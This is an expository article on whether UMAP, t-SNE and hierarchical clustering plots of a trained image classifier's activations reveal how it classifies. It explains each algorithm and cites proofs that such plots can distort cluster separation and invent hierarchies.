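# Whether clustering and UMAP plots show how a trained network classifies, and why its classes may form no hierarchy

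## What is plotted, and what the plots are meant to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, often millions of them, are set by training on labelled examples. Reading these constants one by one doesn't reveal how the network tells a cat from a dog, so researchers look at the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Each picture produces hundreds of these numbers, which researchers usually compress into a visual form such as a scatter plot or a tree.

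Suppose a network has been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A researcher runs 5,000 test images through it, 500 from each class, and records the 512 numbers the network computes for each image just before its answer. UMAP, a program that plots such records in two dimensions, arranges the images in ten clusters, each almost entirely of one class. A second program averages the records of each class and joins similar classes into a tree. In the tree, cat is next to dog and automobile is next to truck, and the top split separates the six animals from the four vehicles.

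The numbers in this case are invented, but the outcome is common. In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) studied a ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. Dai averaged the last convolutional layer's output over the images of each class, computed a distance from the angle between each pair of averages, and repeatedly merged the closest pair to build a tree. Cat and dog joined at the lowest level, and the top level had two large groups. In a UMAP plot, the same layer's output formed separate clusters, while the raw images overlapped.

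A viewer of such plots can easily conclude that the network has formed ten separate concepts, that it treats cats and dogs as similar, that classes far apart on the plot are hard to confuse, and above all that the network classifies in steps, first deciding between animal and vehicle, then which animal. Dai comes close to this last conclusion. A second clustering in the same paper arranges horse images by the filters (small pattern detectors) of one layer. Dai describes the resulting tree as a decision path, on which some filters first test for a head or torso and later ones check for a mane and neck. But the filters of one layer all run at the same time. The order from root to leaf comes from the clustering program, and Dai reports no experiment that switches a filter off to see what depends on it.

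Even the simpler readings of these plots are unreliable. *Mapper Interactive* (2020), which presents a tool for drawing activations as a branching graph, also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the order of the branches in its graph indicated that deer and horse were the most similar classes. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and found t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP, in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Many of the papers used the two methods to judge how distinct classes are or how far apart clusters lie, and Jeon and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for these tasks. They note that people commonly judge class separation from plots meant to explain how a trained model tells its classes apart. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025)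 found that misreadings were common in biology, chemistry, physics and business as well.

### From image to class score

A neural network computes in layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's *activation vector* is the list of its units' activations for one input. Any layer between input and output is a hidden layer, and its activation vectors over many inputs make up a *hidden representation*. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues treat these vectors as a learned alternative description of the input, and the plots show this description.

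A vector of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between two images. To measure the distance between two classes, researchers often use the *class mean*, the average activation vector of all inputs in a class.

The last hidden layer gets most of the attention because only one step follows it. Write h for its activation vector. The network then computes

logits = Wh + b

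where W is a table of weights with one row for each class, and b is a list with one constant for each class. A *logit* is the score that the classifier gives to one class. For cat, the network multiplies the 512 activations by the 512 weights in the cat row, adds up the products and adds the cat constant. The class with the largest logit wins. (A further formula usually turns the logits into probabilities, which leaves their order alone.) Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the standard classifier in the same terms.

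Under this formula, the last step computes all ten logits in parallel and picks the class with the largest, without first deciding between animals and vehicles. If the network uses a hierarchy, it does so in the earlier layers, through the way they arrange h.

Nor is it surprising that the classes come apart. Cat beats dog exactly when

(w_cat − w_dog) · h + (b_cat − b_dog) > 0

where w_cat is the cat row of W and the dot means: multiply matching entries and add. This inequality cuts the space in two with a flat boundary. A network that classifies nearly all its test images correctly must therefore have its classes on the right sides of such boundaries, and one knows this from the accuracy figure alone. The islands could at most add something about the gaps, since a boundary can also run through the middle of a continuous cloud. Rauber and colleagues did find plots and accuracy improving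 together. On photographs of house numbers, a simpler network reached 77% accuracy, and in its t-SNE plot 67% of an image's six nearest neighbours shared its class on average. For a better network the two figures were 94% and 85%.

The inequality also shows how a plot can display structure that does not affect the classification. Only the differences between the rows of W affect which class wins, and ten rows have at most nine independent differences. The choice therefore depends on h through at most nine directions, and shifting h along any of the remaining 503 does not change it. UMAP and clustering programs ordinarily compute distances from all 512 dimensions, so two images may lie far apart in the plot because of differences that have no effect on the last step. How much a trained network's h varies along those 503 directions has to be measured.

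The tools differ in what they preserve. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most, so distances between points can shrink but never grow. A *neighbour embedding*, such as t-SNE or UMAP, keeps near neighbours close together but represents longer distances less accurately. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which two clear clusters appear although the original points are almost equally far apart. Shapes in such a layout also need careful interpretation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) traces a smooth path through a UMAP layout from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but cautions that the path's course in the original space is unknown. Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar items first and then joins the groups. The result is drawn as a tree, called a *dendrogram*, in which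 the height of each join shows the distance at which two groups merge.

### Present, readable, used

Someone who says that a network separates animals from vehicles may mean that the distinction is present in the activations, that another program can extract it from them, or that the network uses it to classify. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The structure is present if, in the 512-dimensional space, the animal means lie closer to one another than to any vehicle mean. Measuring the distances between the vectors settles this without a plot. It helps to repeat the measurement on networks trained from different random starting weights. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports ten such training runs on CIFAR-10, using a network with a two-dimensional representation, so the vectors could be plotted without projection.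 Cat and dog were neighbours in all ten runs, while airplane and bird were neighbours in five.

It is also useful to compare a trained network's plot with an untrained network's. Rauber and colleagues gave handwritten digits to a network with random weights and plotted its last hidden layer. About 84% of an image's nearest neighbours in the plot shared its class, compared with 98% after training. Much of the visible order was already in the images, so a plot can show structure that the network did not learn.

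To show that a structure is readable, a researcher trains a second program, usually a *linear probe*, to extract it. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects activation vectors labelled "animal" or "vehicle", and fits a formula that predicts the label. This formula has the same form as the network's last step but its own weights. The probe's accuracy on new images is the evidence that the structure is readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, calls this kind of evidence correlational, because a layer can carry information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

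The probe shows even less about groups of classes. Suppose ten classes form tight clusters whose means are all equally far apart, so there is no hierarchy. A flat boundary can still separate any set of these classes from the rest, and there are 511 ways to split ten classes in two. A probe would succeed at separating animals from vehicles, but also at separating cat, ship, frog and truck from the other six.

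The claim that a network uses a structure is causal, and the evidence for it is an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a toy network to show why probing is not a substitute. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but setting that unit to 1,000 would leave the output at 9.

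The same thing happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in images that held one to ten of them. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and carries one activation vector per patch through its layers, plus a summary vector for the whole image. In the final layers, probes could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors of patches that held a shape. But when Huang and Chang replaced such a vector with the corresponding one from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same.

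In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing a shape's vector in a one-shape image with its counterpart from a two-shape image changed the network's answer from one to two. So failing to read a structure out of the vectors does not prove that the network doesn't use the information they hold. The experiment covered one trained network, artificial images and 20 image pairs. It shows that what can be read from the vectors and what the network uses can differ, but it gives little evidence of how often they do.

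Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between information that one can decode and information that later computation uses. They also warn against reading too much into an intervention. After a researcher disables one component, others may partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects the response of the whole network. Even a clear effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does. In the CIFAR-10 case, disturbing the animal–vehicle contrast would have to cause the particular errors that the field-guide reading predicts, not just any errors. A cat pushed across that contrast should be classified as some vehicle.

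### Nested, crossed and equally spaced classes

In a *nested hierarchy*, classes belong to superclasses, and the classes in a superclass are closer to each other than to any class outside it. Ten classes can be related without forming such a hierarchy. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) generates hierarchical data by passing features down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation along each branch, so items with a more recent common ancestor are more alike.

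*Crossed structure* arises when similarity comes from independent attributes. A red circle shares its colour with a red square and its shape with a blue circle, and no single tree can represent both similarities. Rauber and colleagues found a natural example in the house numbers, where each digit class split into two clusters, dark digits on light backgrounds and light digits on dark ones. Under *equal spacing*, all classes are the same distance from one another, so they form no groups.

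Invented distances between four CIFAR-10 classes illustrate the difference. The crossed column assumes that distance depends equally on two attributes, whether a class is an animal or a vehicle and whether it belongs to the sky or the ground.

| Pair | Nested | Crossed | Equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird – deer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| airplane – truck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird – airplane | 2 | 1 | 1 |
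| deer – truck | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bird – truck | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| deer – airplane | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

Mixed cases are easy to mistake for hierarchies. If the animal–vehicle contrast counts twice as much as the other contrast, bird lies at distance 1 from deer, 2 from airplane and 2.2 from truck. The two animals now form a proper group, and a tree represents the top split correctly, but it cannot show that bird is nearer to airplane than to truck. Dai raised this possibility for bird and airplane, and found the two rather close together in the trained network.

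Equal spacing is the hardest of the three to draw. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, and ten such points need nine dimensions. Any flat plot of ten equally spaced classes must therefore put some islands closer together than others. Papyan and colleagues found that class means moved towards equal spacing late in training, and their networks included a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the combination that Dai clustered. The two results can both be right, because a clustering program ranks pairs by distance however small the differences are. Cat can join dog first in a tree whose joins are all at nearly the same height.

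## How t-SNE and UMAP draw a plot, and what is proved about the result

Besides distorting equally spaced classes, UMAP can hide large differences in spacing. It first turns the activation vectors into a graph, a set of points with weighted links (edges) between some of them, and then draws the graph in the plane. The drawing stage uses only the graph and a set of starting positions, so a distance that affects neither cannot affect the plot.

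### From activation vectors to a graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced the method in *UMAP*. For each point i, the program finds the k nearest other points, where k is a setting that the user chooses. Write d_ij for the distance from i to its neighbour j, and ρ_i for the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The link from i to j then gets the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

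The program chooses the scale σ_i separately for each point, so that its k weights add up to log₂ k.

Suppose k is 15 and an image's neighbours lie at evenly spaced distances from 1 to 2. The weights must add up to log₂ 15, or about 3.91, which requires a σ of about 0.245. The nearest neighbour gets weight 1, the next gets 0.75, and the fifteenth gets 0.02. If all fifteen distances were ten times as large, ρ and σ would be too, and the weights would stay the same. A tightly packed class and a widely scattered one can therefore produce identical graphs. Even an isolated image has one neighbour at full weight.

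McInnes and colleagues justify this rescaling by assuming that the data lie evenly spread over some curved surface. If points look sparse in one region, the method treats distances there as stretched and shrinks them. They admit that real data rarely meet this assumption. They also note a drawback of the rescaling, that it gives every point its own measure of distance and these measures may be inconsistent with each other.

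The disagreement shows up as two different weights for the same pair. UMAP merges them into one:

μ_ij = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) · w(j→i)

The combined weight is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, where the two original weights are the events' probabilities. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.4 give 0.85. If j is among i's neighbours but i is not among j's, the pair keeps its single weight. If neither is among the other's neighbours, the pair has no edge.

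### From the graph to the plane

For two points at distance r in the plane, UMAP computes a closeness

ν = 1 / (1 + a·r^(2b))

UMAP fits the constants a and b so that ν stays near 1 up to a distance called min-dist and then falls. The user sets min-dist, which McInnes and colleagues call "essentially aesthetic". It controls how tightly points can pack, so how compact an island looks depends partly on the user's taste.

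The layout should give high ν to pairs with high μ. UMAP's published loss, the quantity that the layout is meant to make small, adds up this expression over all pairs:

μ log(μ/ν) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν))

Reducing the first term pulls strongly linked points together, because the term grows with the distance between them. Reducing the second pushes unlinked points apart, because it grows as they get closer. With a and b both equal to 1, the pull has strength 2r/(1 + r²) and the push 2/(r(1 + r²)), where r is the distance between the points. Both equal 1 at distance 1. At distance 10, the pull is about 0.2 and the push about 0.002.

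With 5,000 images there are about 12.5 million pairs, too many to compute at every step. UMAP goes through the edges instead, using each with probability μ. It pulls one end of the edge towards the other, then pushes the same end away from a few points picked at random from the whole data set. The step size shrinks to zero over the run.

This shortcut changes the loss. In the formula, two unlinked points repel each other with weight 1. In the sampled version, one pass pushes image i away from image c an average of m·D_i/n times, where m is the number of random picks per pull, D_i is the sum of the edge weights at i, and n is the number of images. For k = 15, D_i averages between 4 and 8. With five picks and 5,000 images, the push therefore has a weight of 0.004 to 0.008, more than a hundred times weaker than in the formula, and it weakens further as the number of images grows. The white space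 in a plot is therefore not a reliable guide to the separation that the published formula would produce.

UMAP normally computes the starting positions from the graph by a *spectral* method, which minimizes how much the coordinates differ between connected points. The starting positions can also be random.

### Where t-SNE differs

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, ten years before UMAP. It has no cut-off at k neighbours. Each point i spreads a total probability of 1 over all other points:

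p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The sum in the denominator runs over every point k other than i. The user controls σ_i through the *perplexity*, the effective number of neighbours. If i's probabilities were equal for 30 points and zero for the rest, its perplexity would be 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50. The program then averages the probability from i to j with the one from j to i and divides by the number of points, which gives one value p_ij per pair.

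In the plane, t-SNE uses the closeness 1/(1 + r²) and divides it by the sum over all pairs, which gives q_ij. Because the q values must add up to 1, bringing one pair together lowers the share of every other pair, and this is where the repulsion comes from. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

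t-SNE's loss function heavily penalises a layout that separates close neighbours, but only lightly penalises one that places distant points together. Traditionally, the points start at random positions. Most programs begin with *early exaggeration*, multiplying all the similarities p_ij by a constant α so that attraction between points dominates. Van der Maaten's 2014 program sets α to 12 for the first 250 steps.

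### Ten classes and the gaps between them

Take the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images again, with 500 in each class, and let k be 15. Suppose every image has its 15 nearest neighbours in its own class, at distances between 1 and 2, and images of different classes are at least 5 apart. The graph then has no edge between classes.

If the whole dog class moves away until it is 50 from every other class, the distances within each class don't change, so every ρ, σ and weight stays the same. UMAP therefore builds the same graph for a gap of 50 as for a gap of 5. The graph is also the same whether cat lies next to dog and far from truck, or next to truck and far from dog. With the same starting positions and random picks, UMAP would produce exactly the same plot in every case.

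No edge pulls one island towards another, and the push between islands depends only on their distance in the plane. The push weakens as they move apart but never reaches zero, so they keep drifting apart until the last step. Their arrangement comes from their starting positions and this drift.

A spectral start doesn't help when the graph falls into ten separate pieces, because the method can give each piece almost any position without creating a difference along an edge. Infinitely many arrangements are equally good, and the solver returns one of them. McInnes and colleagues advise care with the spectral start when a small k breaks the graph into pieces. A program can instead place the pieces according to the distances between their means in the original space. That start contains information about the classes, but a reader can't tell from the plot how much of it remains.

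t-SNE gives the same result in this example, although no p_ij is exactly zero. If σ is 0.5, an image at distance 5 enters the formula with a factor of about 2 × 10⁻²², and an image at distance 50 with an even smaller one, so both factors are too small to move an island.

Real classes may be less cleanly separated. If some cats have dogs among their 15 nearest neighbours, edges link the two islands and pull them together, so their closeness in the plot has a basis in the data. The arrangement of the islands means less when they look more cleanly separated. McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP arguably captures more large-scale structure than t-SNE. Their evidence includes a plot of handwritten digits in which 4, 7 and 9 form one clump and 3, 5 and 8 another. Those points were raw pixel vectors, and ambiguous digits probably linked the groups. A well-trained classifier may remove such links,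 so this evidence may not apply to plots of its classes.

### Proofs that clusters survive

A plot can still correctly show which images belong together, and theorems support this for t-SNE. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) studied the early exaggeration phase. They call a group of points a cluster if every pair in it has at least a tenth of the affinity p_ij that it would have if each point spread its affinity evenly over the group. They also assume that all points start inside a tiny square and that α and the step size h suit the data. Each cluster in the plot then shrinks exponentially fast until it reaches a size that depends on how much affinity its points have with points in other clusters.

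The proof rests on a simplification. While all points lie in a tiny square, 1/(1 + r²) is close to 1 for every pair, and each step is approximately

y_i ← y_i + hα Σ_j p_ij (y_j − y_i)

where y_i is the position of point i in the plane. If nearly all of its affinity goes to its own cluster, the point moves part of the way towards a weighted average of its cluster mates. Repeating this draws the cluster together. The theorem doesn't rule out that two clusters shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start, but do not prove it.

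Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) closed this gap in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. Their proof requires three conditions. First, each cluster must have a number b such that no squared distance inside the cluster is below b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b. The small number γ measures how uniform the distances are. Second, squared distances between two clusters must be at least 1 + γ log n times the larger b, where n is the number of points. This factor is about 1.85 for γ = 0.1 and 5,000 points. Third, no cluster may be much smaller than average. Under these conditions, with probability at least 0.99, early exaggeration produces a layout in which every point is at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point in it.

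The condition allows clusters with a lot of overlap. For round clouds of points in d dimensions, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors, although each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). For 512 dimensions these figures are roughly 5 and 23. Projecting onto a few directions, as PCA does, can blur such clouds together, so t-SNE's ability to separate them is an advantage.

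The proof of the strongest guarantee for t-SNE also shows that, in this phase, the arrangement of the islands is accidental. At the random start, the mean positions of the clusters differ slightly by chance. Arora and colleagues prove that the islands stay apart by showing that each step moves these means so little that the clusters contract before the means can move far. The islands therefore end up near where the random start placed them. The original distances between clusters have to be large enough for the theorem to apply, but they do not determine which islands become neighbours.

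It is less clear how far the theorem covers ordinary use. It requires α to be much larger than c²·√n·log n, where c is the number of clusters, and much smaller than n. For ten classes and 5,000 images, α would have to be much larger than about 60,000 and much smaller than 5,000, so no α appears to qualify, although the theorem leaves constants open. Arora and colleagues also remark that the sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size, which here would be 500 rather than 30. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found numerical examples where the layout right after early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one. Neither theorem covers the steps after early exaggeration or UMAP.

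### Proofs that the same plot can come from different data

These theorems show that clustered data gives a clustered plot. Someone looking at a plot has to infer the data's structure from the plot, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* shows that the plot can't establish how well separated the clusters are in the data. The paper measures separation by the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is u to its own cluster and v to the nearest other cluster, the score is (v − u) divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means strong separation and a score near 0 means almost none. For any data set with a given clustering and any fraction, however small, there is a second data set whose average score is that fraction of the first one's, and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts at every perplexity.

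The proof adds the same constant C to every squared distance. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose images in the same class are 1 apart and images in different classes are 5 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 25, and the silhouette score is 0.8. Adding 10,000 makes the squared distances 10,001 and 10,025, so the distances become 100.005 and 100.125. The silhouette score falls to about 0.001, but t-SNE draws the same clusters.

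Linderman and Steinerberger had concluded that, with a large enough α, k islands in a plot imply exactly k clusters in the data. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of a cluster. Linderman and Steinerberger's definition depends on the affinities p_ij, which are identical in the two data sets. Adding a constant to the distances also leaves their ranking unchanged, so the plot does not get the neighbours wrong. But it cannot show how much closer an image is to its own class than to the others.

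The theorem may not apply exactly to a hidden layer, because the second data set may need one dimension fewer than it has points. For 5,000 images, that could be 4,999 dimensions, more than a layer of 512 units has. A layer can still produce something close to that data set, because independent noise in many units adds a similar amount to every squared distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* plots two round clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rises, the distances become almost equal while the plot hardly changes. This can also count as a strength, since t-SNE finds the groups despite the noise.

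For UMAP, the same paper reports experiments but proves no theorem. On single-cell measurements, UMAP drew nearly the same clusters for the original data and for a version with almost equal distances, though it placed the clusters differently. An exact counterpart follows from UMAP's weight formula if a constant is added to the distances themselves rather than to their squares. This increases every d_ij and every ρ_i by the same amount, so d_ij − ρ_i doesn't change, and neither does the graph. Points with these new distances exist if the constant is large enough, because points in enough dimensions can match any table of nearly equal distances.

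*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* also proves that any two layouts t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from two nearly identical data sets. The corresponding squared distances in these data sets can differ by less than 1%, or by less than any other margin one chooses. The proof again adds constants, which bring both data sets close to one arrangement where all points are equally far apart, without changing either plot. In an experiment with 200 points arranged this way, changing the squared distances by up to 1% was enough to produce strikingly different plots, and UMAP was similarly unstable. The theorem concerns individual points that are all nearly equally far apart, so it doesn't apply directly to a network whose class means are equally spaced while the images of each class stay close together.

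Unusual images are also hard to recognise in these plots. Whatever the data and the perplexity, t-SNE cannot place one point much further from the others than about three and a half times the width of the area they cover. Each point's total affinity to the others has a fixed minimum, which pulls even an extreme outlier back towards them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. UMAP behaved similarly in experiments and tended to put outliers deep inside clusters. An image with a very unusual representation in the network may therefore appear in the middle of an island.

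Li and Mossel examined the layouts with the lowest possible t-SNE loss. If more than three points are all equally far apart, the two-dimensional layout with the lowest loss puts them all in the same place. For many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. Programs usually stop at a layout that is only locally best, so users rarely see this collapse, but a lower loss evidently does not always give a better picture. Li and Mossel also showed that every way of drawing such random points in the plane, including UMAP, gives almost every point a close neighbour in the plot that was far away in the original space.

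### Checking a plot against its graph

If UMAP splits a class into two islands, the split may already be in the graph, or the drawing stage may have produced it. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) propose two measures that distinguish these cases using class labels and the graph, without a plot.

The *precision* of an image is the share of its total edge weight that goes to images of its own class. *Recall* asks whether the class holds together, and has a parameter α, unrelated to the exaggeration factor, that sets how strict it is:

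recall = T / (T + α·F + (1 − α)·G)

For each image, T is the number of neighbours from the same class, and F is the number of images in the class that are not neighbours. G is the number of those non-neighbours that have no path to the image along edges within the class. At α = 0, an image has full recall if a chain of edges connects it to every other member of its class, while at α = 1 it needs a direct edge to each of them.

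In the ten-class example, every image has precision 1. If each class forms a single piece, recall at α = 0 is also 1. At α = 1, recall averages between 0.03 and 0.06, since an image has edges to only about 15 to 30 of the 499 other images in its class. These values are the same whether the gap is 5 or 50.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues applied the measures to 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from brain scans, in eight classes. They ran UMAP twice with the same default settings, including k = 15. In one plot, a second class split a small class in two. In the other, the small class was whole. Its recall was very high, so it was a single piece in the graph and the drawing stage had split it. A few of its points had lower precision because they shared edges with the second class, so the two classes really were close.

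The measures can also show that labels and clusters disagree. For 735 recordings of human activity with six labels, the UMAP graph had many edges among three of the labels, many between two others, and few between the sixth and the rest, so the data looked more like three groups than six. Here the graph contained information about relations between classes because the classes overlapped.

When classes don't overlap, the measures cannot help with such relations. Van der Hoorn and colleagues acknowledge that the graph doesn't contain distances between classes. A perfect score is therefore evidence for the islands but not for their arrangement. Recall at α = 0 is also easy to satisfy, because one weak edge between two halves of a class is enough to count them as a single piece.

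### What careful settings can repair

Defenders of these plots can blame many of the failures on bad settings, and they are right about some of them. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran t-SNE on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At perplexity 2, it broke each cluster into many fragments, but at 5 each cluster was connected. At 68, every point had a direct edge to every other point in its cluster and to no point outside it. Above 68, edges appeared between clusters, and at 149 they carried most of the edge weight.

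Larger neighbourhoods also reduce patterns that come from chance. McInnes and colleagues drew points uniformly at random from a cube, so the data had no real clusters, but UMAP plots with a small k still showed structure. A larger k gave a better plot, and they expect more data to help too.

A better start or a stronger early phase can prevent some distortions. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on points along a simple line. With a random start and default settings, the line came out tangled, and later steps could not untangle it. With a much larger α, t-SNE recovered the line. Reusing the same starting positions also makes plots repeatable, but it doesn't make an arbitrary arrangement informative.

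Often no single setting suits all classes. On the nerve-fibre data, van der Hoorn and colleagues searched for the perplexity that best balanced precision and recall over all eight classes, and found 606. At that setting, one large class was still in several pieces and needed a perplexity of about 1,331. At 4,609 it became denser, but three other classes moved close to it and to one another.

Even if k is larger than a class, UMAP may not register the distances between classes. With k = 600 and classes of 500, every image must have at least 101 neighbours from other classes. But UMAP shrinks σ until the weights of all 600 neighbours add up to only log₂ 600, or about 9.2. If the distances within a class are evenly spread from 1 to 2 and the other classes begin at distance 5, the edge to each outside neighbour gets a weight below 10⁻⁹⁰, and in practice UMAP never uses it.

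With a perplexity of 600 in t-SNE, an image's 499 classmates are not enough, so σ grows until images from other classes also receive non-negligible probability, the nearest classes first. The plot can then reflect whether cat is nearer to dog or to truck, but the attraction between classes also starts to blur the clusters.

The theorems on the strength of separation and on outliers hold for all perplexities, so changing the perplexity does not remove these faults. No setting lets a flat plot show ten class means equally spaced, either. But ten means have only 45 pairwise distances, which a researcher can compute directly from the activation vectors and print beside the plot.

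## How hierarchical clustering builds a tree, and how to test whether the tree is real

A table of 45 distances is hard to read, so researchers often run a clustering program on it and look at the dendrogram instead. The tree is easier to read because it contains less information. It joins ten classes in nine steps, so at most nine different heights replace the 45 distances. The program draws a tree regardless of how much information this loses.

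### Joining the closest pair

The usual method is *agglomerative*, meaning it builds groups from the bottom up. *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms* (Fernández and Gómez, 2008) sets out the steps. Every item starts as its own cluster. The program finds the two closest clusters, merges them, computes the distance from the new cluster to each of the others, and repeats until one cluster is left.

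Once a cluster has several members, the program needs a rule for its distance to another cluster. This rule is the *linkage*. For clusters A and B, with x running over the members of A and y over the members of B, the common choices are:

- single linkage: the smallest d(x, y)
- complete linkage: the largest d(x, y)
- average linkage: the mean of d(x, y) over all pairs

Fernández and Gómez give an example with four items, p, q, r and s, whose distances match points at 0, 2, 4 and 7 on a line. Under single linkage, p, q and r join at height 2 and s joins them at 3. Under average linkage, the program must first break a tie, because p and r are both 2 from q. If it merges p with q, there is another tie, because r is 3 from both the new cluster (the mean of 4 and 2) and s. Merging r with s then gives two pairs that join at 4.5. The other choices leave s on its own until the last join at 5. Anyone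 who saw only the tree with two pairs would conclude that r is closer to s than to q, although r is 3 from s and 2 from q.

Fernández and Gómez complain that software often breaks such ties arbitrarily and without warning. They propose merging all tied clusters in one step. Exact ties are rare among activation vectors, but near-ties are not, and a difference in the third decimal place can then determine the shape of the tree.

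The linkage also affects the kind of clusters formed. According to *Versatile linkage* (2019), single linkage tends to produce elongated clusters and complete linkage tight ones, while average linkage avoids both extremes.

### Clustering by density

Single linkage produces long clusters because a few stray points can connect two dense groups. Suppose the cat and dog images form dense groups 10 apart, with nine odd images spaced 1 apart on the line between them. Each step along the line has length 1, so single linkage merges the two groups at height 1. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes HDBSCAN, which reduces this *chaining* by taking density into account.

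HDBSCAN gives each image a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones. The program then replaces the distance between images a and b with

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

and runs single linkage on the new distances. With k = 5, the image in the middle of the line has its nearest neighbours at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so its core distance is 3. The islands now merge at 3 instead of 1.

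The user also sets a minimum cluster size. Working down from the top of the tree, HDBSCAN accepts a split only if both parts reach this size. Otherwise it treats the smaller part as points that have dropped out of the cluster. It then selects non-overlapping clusters from the remaining branches, choosing those that persist over a wide range of densities. It leaves images outside these clusters unassigned, as noise. In the example, a minimum size of 50 would leave the images in the middle of the line as noise.

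McInnes and Healy recommend this for exploring data, because a program that can leave points unassigned gives some sign when clusters are poor or absent. Ordinary linkage cannot leave points unassigned. It produces a list of clusters only after someone cuts the dendrogram at a chosen height, and *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) points out that the criterion for the cut has to come from outside the method.

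HDBSCAN works better on individual images than on class means, since ten points are too few to estimate a density. It can test whether each class forms a dense clump, but it is less useful for the levels above the classes, because its tree still comes from single linkage. If ten clumps are almost equally far apart, which of them merge first depends on tiny differences in distance.

Its persistence score does show how weak such a level is. The score measures the range of 1/distance over which each image belongs to a branch, and adds up these ranges for all the images in the branch. If cat and dog merge at a distance of 1.98 and join the rest at 2.01, their shared branch scores only about 0.0075 per image. A class that splits off at 1.98 and holds together down to 0.5 scores about 1.5 per image.

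### Three arrangements of four classes

In a simple nested hierarchy, cat and dog are 1 apart, automobile and truck are 1 apart, and every animal is 3 from every vehicle. Average linkage joins each pair at height 1, then joins the two pairs at height 3. Single and complete linkage give the same tree because all four animal–vehicle distances are equal.

If all four classes are instead 2 apart, every join comes at height 2, and the correct drawing is one node with four branches. A standard program merges two clusters at a time, so it has to put the joins in an arbitrary order. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that no method restricted to two-way joins can avoid this. If three items are interchangeable, a two-way tree has to group two of them before the third, and the distances don't determine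 which two, so the result depends on how the items are labelled.

Measured class means are never exactly equidistant. Suppose measurement gives these values:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| cat – dog | 1.98 |
| automobile – truck | 1.99 |
| dog – automobile | 2.00 |
| cat – truck | 2.01 |
| dog – truck | 2.01 |
| cat – automobile | 2.02 |

Average linkage joins cat with dog at a height of 1.98, automobile with truck at 1.99, and the two pairs at 2.01. This tree has the same shape as the one for the nested classes, and only the heights differ. If the figure omits the height axis, or starts it just below 1.98, a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

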